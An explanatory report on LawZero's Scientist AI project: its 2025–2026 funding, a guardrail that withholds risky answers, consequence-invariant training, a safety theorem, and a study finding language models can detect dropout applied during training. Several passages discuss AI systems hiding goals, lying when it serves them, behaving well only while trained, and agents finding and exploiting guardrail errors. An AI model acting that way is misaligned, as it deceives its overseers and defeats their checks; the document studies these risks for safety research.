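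In August 2025 the Gates Foundation also gave LawZero a grant of undisclosed size for safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). LawZero had by then raised more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at its launch, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) gives the launch funding as $40 million without naming the currency. This is probably the same amount in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was worth about C$41 million in June 2025.

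Government support followed in 2026. On 14 February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Canadian government's letter of intent to back LawZero dates from the same month. The Logic reported that LawZero could not yet say how much funding it was seeking.

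On 16 September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing infrastructure in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero became a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure, but the two governments will provide most of its money if they pay close to the full amount.

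LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio named two early products. One is software that rewrites training text to separate claims from facts. The other is a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model, one that anyone can download and train further. He expected full agents with strong guarantees to take years.

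### Would it come in time?

AI companies are already building the systems that Scientist AI is supposed to make safer, and they may finish before Scientist AI is ready. Bengio therefore aims to have something useful ready at every stage. A fine-tuned guardrail needs far less computing power than a new model, and companies could add it to the monitors they already use. This would reduce the risk somewhat and allow time to develop better versions.

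Bengio's mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so they would not cover the fine-tuned guardrail. He told 80,000 Hours that it would probably be fine anyway. But the fine-tuned version, which is the most likely to arrive in time, has the weakest theoretical support, so experiments would have to show that it works.

He described two kinds of experiment that LawZero could run. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger model step by step and measure whether deception declines. In both cases LawZero would need to show that the model remains capable, which has proved difficult. It found that the benchmark scores of most open-weight models fall after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because the developers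 had fitted the models too closely to the tests, so a drop in scores might reveal little about Scientist AI itself.

### Could LawZero afford it?

LawZero's budget is tiny by industry standards. In the April interview, 80,000 Hours said AI companies together were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure and training runs. C$300 million is less than 0.2% of even US$200 billion.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the total includes data centres used to serve customers as well as to train models. A single training run costs far less. For example, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about US$140 million if each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and cost US$2 an hour.

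LawZero could conceivably pay for one such run, but not for the staff and the many trial runs needed to make it succeed. Better methods could lower the cost. Bengio says Scientist AI can use any improvement in network design, because it differs from ordinary models only in its training objective and the form of its data. That helps LawZero only when companies publish their improvements.

Bengio expects a full-scale model to require billions of dollars, which he hopes companies or governments will provide once LawZero has a proof of concept. He agreed that using Scientist AI to monitor an ordinary agent would roughly double a company's computing costs, but suggested that the guardrail could be smaller than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, in which Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the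 AI it checks, so that the agent can't easily get round it. If they were right in 2025, a smaller guardrail would work only for weaker agents, and companies would still have to pay roughly double to monitor the most dangerous ones.

### Would companies want it?

LawZero depends on others to pay for the full system, so demand matters more than its own budget. Companies want agents that complete tasks, and a system that only returns probabilities is a poor substitute. Bengio replies that an agent could be built on the predictor and learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, though this is still a prediction. He reasons that it would look for causes, and that knowledge of causes should carry over better to unfamiliar situations.

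Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that the approach was more capable, because he thought companies would then be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy keeping up with one another to consider a different approach. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported Bengio as saying that leaders at the major AI companies share many of his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good.

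Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve existing methods. If the current path carries a 50% risk of disaster and simple fixes could reduce it to 10%, those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, four times as much as a perfect method could remove afterwards. Bengio did not dispute the arithmetic, but he argued that society should pursue both, since Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies already spend and the fixes might fail as AI systems get better at evading them. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it gives an individual company little reason to switch.

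The first customers might instead be banks, armed forces and others for whom an unreliable agent is too risky. Bengio also hopes that a coalition of countries will fund advanced AI jointly, partly so that no single company or government controls it. The Canadian and German commitment is a small step toward this.

Fortune reported that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He later attributed the change mainly to about eight months of mathematical work, which convinced him that unintended loss of control has a technical solution. He does not assume that companies will adopt it in time. He now considers it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power, which Scientist AI would not prevent. On the day Canada and Germany announced their funding, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards similar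 to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

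## 2026: the mathematical case that an honest predictor is safe

In July 2026 LawZero published the mathematics behind Bengio's new optimism. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained only to estimate what is true is very unlikely to develop dangerous goals of its own. Their argument covers one component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

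### From a flat-earth claim to an answer

The Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model trained on that page learns to produce the sentence. Scientist AI's training data would instead contain a record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. It marks each record as either a fact or a communication act, which is a statement by a particular source at a particular time. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proven statements count as facts.

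The record does not establish whether the Earth really accelerates upward. A network called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. When someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the hidden statements. The Predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that the Earth accelerates upward, not just the probability that a flat-earther would say so. The claim's probability should end up close to zero because it conflicts with most of the other data.

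The Predictor can answer a user's question immediately, or the Explainer can propose several sets of hidden statements and the system can average the resulting answers. The user can read those statements as an explanation.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would come to repeat it, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who say it. But the Predictor still has to work out how reliable each source is. Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that repetition makes a sentence probable without making it true, and that agreement between independent sources is a better sign of truth. Suppose a source is twice as likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Ten independent sources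 making the claim then multiply its odds by 1,024, but ten websites that copied one source only double them. Contextualization keeps the names and dates that could reveal the copying, but the Predictor has to learn to use them.

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also list the properties the training objective needs and suggest a possible structure, but do not give a finished objective.

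### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The Predictor's answer goes first to the scaffold, ordinary software that decides what to release. The scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event if the user sees the answer, $p_1$, and if the user doesn't, $p_0$. The designers choose the event. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α:

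$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

An answer about the flat-earth claim would hardly change any risk, so the scaffold would release it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a harder example, in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% estimate would lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, and a guardrail with α set to 0.5 would withhold the answer.

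For small risks, the rule depends on how many times larger an answer makes the risk. With α at 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million, but allows one that raises it from 50% to 60%. It is therefore strictest about rare catastrophes. The guardrail also treats not answering as safe, which would be wrong if a doctor urgently needed to know the antidote. Unlike the 2024 guardrail, which relied on a pessimistic theory, this one averages over theories, so any extra caution has to come from a low α.

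When releasing a forecast could change the outcome it predicts, as in the bank example, the scaffold looks for a forecast that would still be correct after its release. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. This requires the Predictor to answer questions of the form "what would happen if the answer were 30%?" Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to these questions as an open problem.

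### Consequence invariance

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so it fails if the Predictor slants them. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this through consequence invariance, which means training never favours a Predictor for the effects its answers would have in the world. Training uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not feed the effects of released answers back into the same training run or use them to choose between versions. For example, a company that trained five versions and kept the one with the happiest users would break the rule. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and developers can add the observed effects to the dataset for a later run.

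The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally probable under the prior, swapping them should make no difference to training. The paper illustrates this with a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right along the whole numbers. The Predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and its published forecast becomes the actual probability, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the Predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them.

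Swapping left and right gives an equally probable world. A consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts must therefore mirror each other around zero, so the forecasts at 3 and at −3 must add up to 100%:

| Where the forecasts steer the marker | Forecast of a step right at −3 | Forecast of a step right at 3 | Does the symmetry permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 5, from everywhere | 75% | 75% | No |
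| To 0, from everywhere | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| To 5 from the right of zero, to −5 from the left | 25% | 75% | Yes |

The symmetry rules out steering the marker to 5 from every position, but it does not rule out steering it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It also lets the Predictor pull a marker already on the right towards 5, provided it pulls a marker on the left equally hard towards −5. How much protection this gives in the real world depends on whether a harmful outcome has equally probable counterparts that the Predictor can express. The paper does not analyse that question.

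A network with random initial weights makes lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor that exists during training. They acknowledge that testing for this symmetry from the outside is difficult, and they have not yet established exactly how it relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences.

### The theorem

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the main theorem limits the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit the designers set. The proof sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. It then uses two quantities:

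- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To prove it, let $w_B$ be the probability that the Predictor is in band $B$ at that step, and let $d_B$ be the probability that a Predictor in that band is dangerous. By the two definitions, $d_B$ is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. Adding up the bands gives

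$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) = \sum_B w_B\, d_B \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B w_B = C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

because the $w_B$ sum to 1.

If one in a billion random Predictors in the worst band were dangerous and training multiplied that share by a factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ of at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million. But if training made every Predictor dangerous, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be at least a billion, and the theorem's limit on the probability would be 100% or more. The theorem is simple algebra once one assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and that limit has to be low to be useful. Nobody has measured the initial share or $C_{\text{bad}}$, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

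They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in the training signal rewards a Predictor for being dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if they happened to share some feature that it does reward. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would require many errors that all fit together.

### Ten thousand errors or one

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful replies to each user, and that the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent.

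However, a single network judges all 10,000 replies, so one flaw could cause every error. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 treats any warmly worded reply as safe, and the chatbot words all its harmful replies warmly. The share of Predictors that are dangerous is then at least 10<sup>−3</sup>, however many users there are. If warm wording usually accompanies good advice in the training data, training might make this flaw 100 times as common, and the probability of a dangerous Predictor would reach 10%.

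Networks do learn shortcuts like this. Lopez-Paz recalls the well-known example of a network that learned to tell cows from camels by whether the background was green or beige. It classified its training pictures perfectly but misclassified every new picture of a cow on a beach.

An appendix to the safety case gives a geometric argument that dangerous Predictors should be rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions matter for a certain harm, and a Predictor's errors point in a random direction, about 1% of its total squared error falls on those 100 questions. By the paper's formula, the probability that at least 5% falls on them is below 10<sup>−89</sup>. According to the paper, this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises. The flaw in the chatbot's guardrail could be such a case, since it would rarely matter in ordinary conversations.

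### The result for unlimited computing

A simpler result does not require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. It assumes that, as training computation grows without limit, the Predictor's answers converge to the Bayesian posterior for nearly all the questions people will ask. The risk of using the Predictor then approaches the risk of using the posterior itself. This result does not guarantee safety at any particular point in training, when the Predictor is still imperfect.

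Like the main safety case, the fallback also assumes that a perfect posterior behind the guardrail would be safe over the whole deployment. As in the bandit experiment, checking each step separately doesn't ensure this. If α is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.009, the total increase could be 9, which would turn a risk of one in a million into about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole deployment and dividing it among the answers.

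### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A common objection is that a network trained to predict well might develop a goal in its weights that nobody rewarded. It could then answer most questions honestly but lie when that served the goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to show up in one of two ways. If it shaped the Explainer's hidden statements, people could read it there, and statements that didn't support the final answer would create inconsistencies that training penalises. Otherwise, it would have to cause a sustained pattern of errors about harm. They argue that the required pattern is rare and that these errors would raise the loss, because training must include a minimum share of questions about harm.

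The weak point of the reply is that a single goal can produce thousands of matching errors, so counting the errors gives little indication of how rare such a goal is. The stronger part is that consequence-invariant training, unlike reinforcement learning, does not reward a network for acquiring the goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether a goal could still arise as a by-product of learning to predict people who have goals.

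A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has learned. A network might contain the information that a bridge is unsafe but answer as a typical inspector would. For Scientist AI, the danger is that "the bridge is safe" comes to mean "an expert would call the bridge safe". Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the literal meaning because a single fact about the bridge can explain measurements, reports and arguments from many sources, whereas a hidden second meaning would make the explanation longer. This argument is most convincing where there are measurements to check. If experts share the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, both meanings fit the data.

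Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved this problem, since a network may hold knowledge that it cannot express in words, but they argue that safety doesn't require a full solution. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it was confident.

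### What the safety case leaves out

The argument covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. People could still misuse an honest Predictor, for example by removing the guardrail and asking about weapons. The paper also excludes honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would happen in reality, so a hazard with no sign in the data would not count. The argument also doesn't cover data that someone has selected to distort the posterior, or interactions between several Predictors.

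People also have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that a powerful optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training never rewards the Predictor for getting round the guardrail.

The paper also leaves out agents built on the Predictor, for which that reassurance is weaker. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin that software could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. For example, the agent would choose a plan with a 70% chance of achieving both goals over one with a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal but only a 40% chance of achieving both. Bengio said that a modified form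 of training could give the agent the same kind of guarantee, using similar mathematics. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described agents as a subject of current research.

The 2024 problem of agents finding a guardrail's errors applies here too. If the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe, a search through a million harmful plans will turn up about 100 such errors. A guarantee for agents would have to account for these errors. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, for example when an agent is about to install a software patch.

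### What LawZero has tested

LawZero had not published a trained Scientist AI by late November 2026. At that time, its *Research* page listed theory, overviews and a study of existing language models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would donate computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing models could tell that they are being trained. A model that could tell might behave well during training and differently afterwards. The researchers disturbed the internal signals of eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence. They applied either random noise or dropout, which sets random signals to zero and which developers normally use only during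 training. Then they asked the models multiple-choice questions about what had happened.

When the researchers disturbed one of two sentences strongly enough, every model identified the disturbed sentence with around 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. When given a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings that still let the models answer simple questions, most reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

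Telling dropout from noise was much harder. One model, Qwen3-32B, answered "dropout" almost every time, though its accuracy at identifying noise rose from 4.4% to 14.5% as the noise got stronger. When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern, which suggests the model connected the disturbances with the meanings of the words. After seeing labelled examples, three of the eight models averaged above 75%.

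The study shows that models can detect dropout, a possible sign of training that is unrelated to the content of the prompt. Developers of Scientist AI would have to check for this too. But the study tested ordinary language models trained on ordinary text, not Scientist AI, and it doesn't show that any model behaves differently when it detects dropout.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests that could prove their assumptions wrong:

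- **Search for dangerous Predictors.** Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points and look for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute a small $R_{\text{shell}}$, but finding none would not confirm it. Random networks nearly all have a high loss, so estimating the dangerous share at low loss would need special sampling methods, which the authors suggest borrowing from statistical physics.
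- **Look for signs that training favours them.** Researchers would check whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which Predictors are dangerous. If it does, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.
- **Check that the Predictor separates truth from talk.** Researchers would compare its answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and see whether they stay consistent when the wording or language changes. They would include subjects where the training data contain many claims but few established facts.
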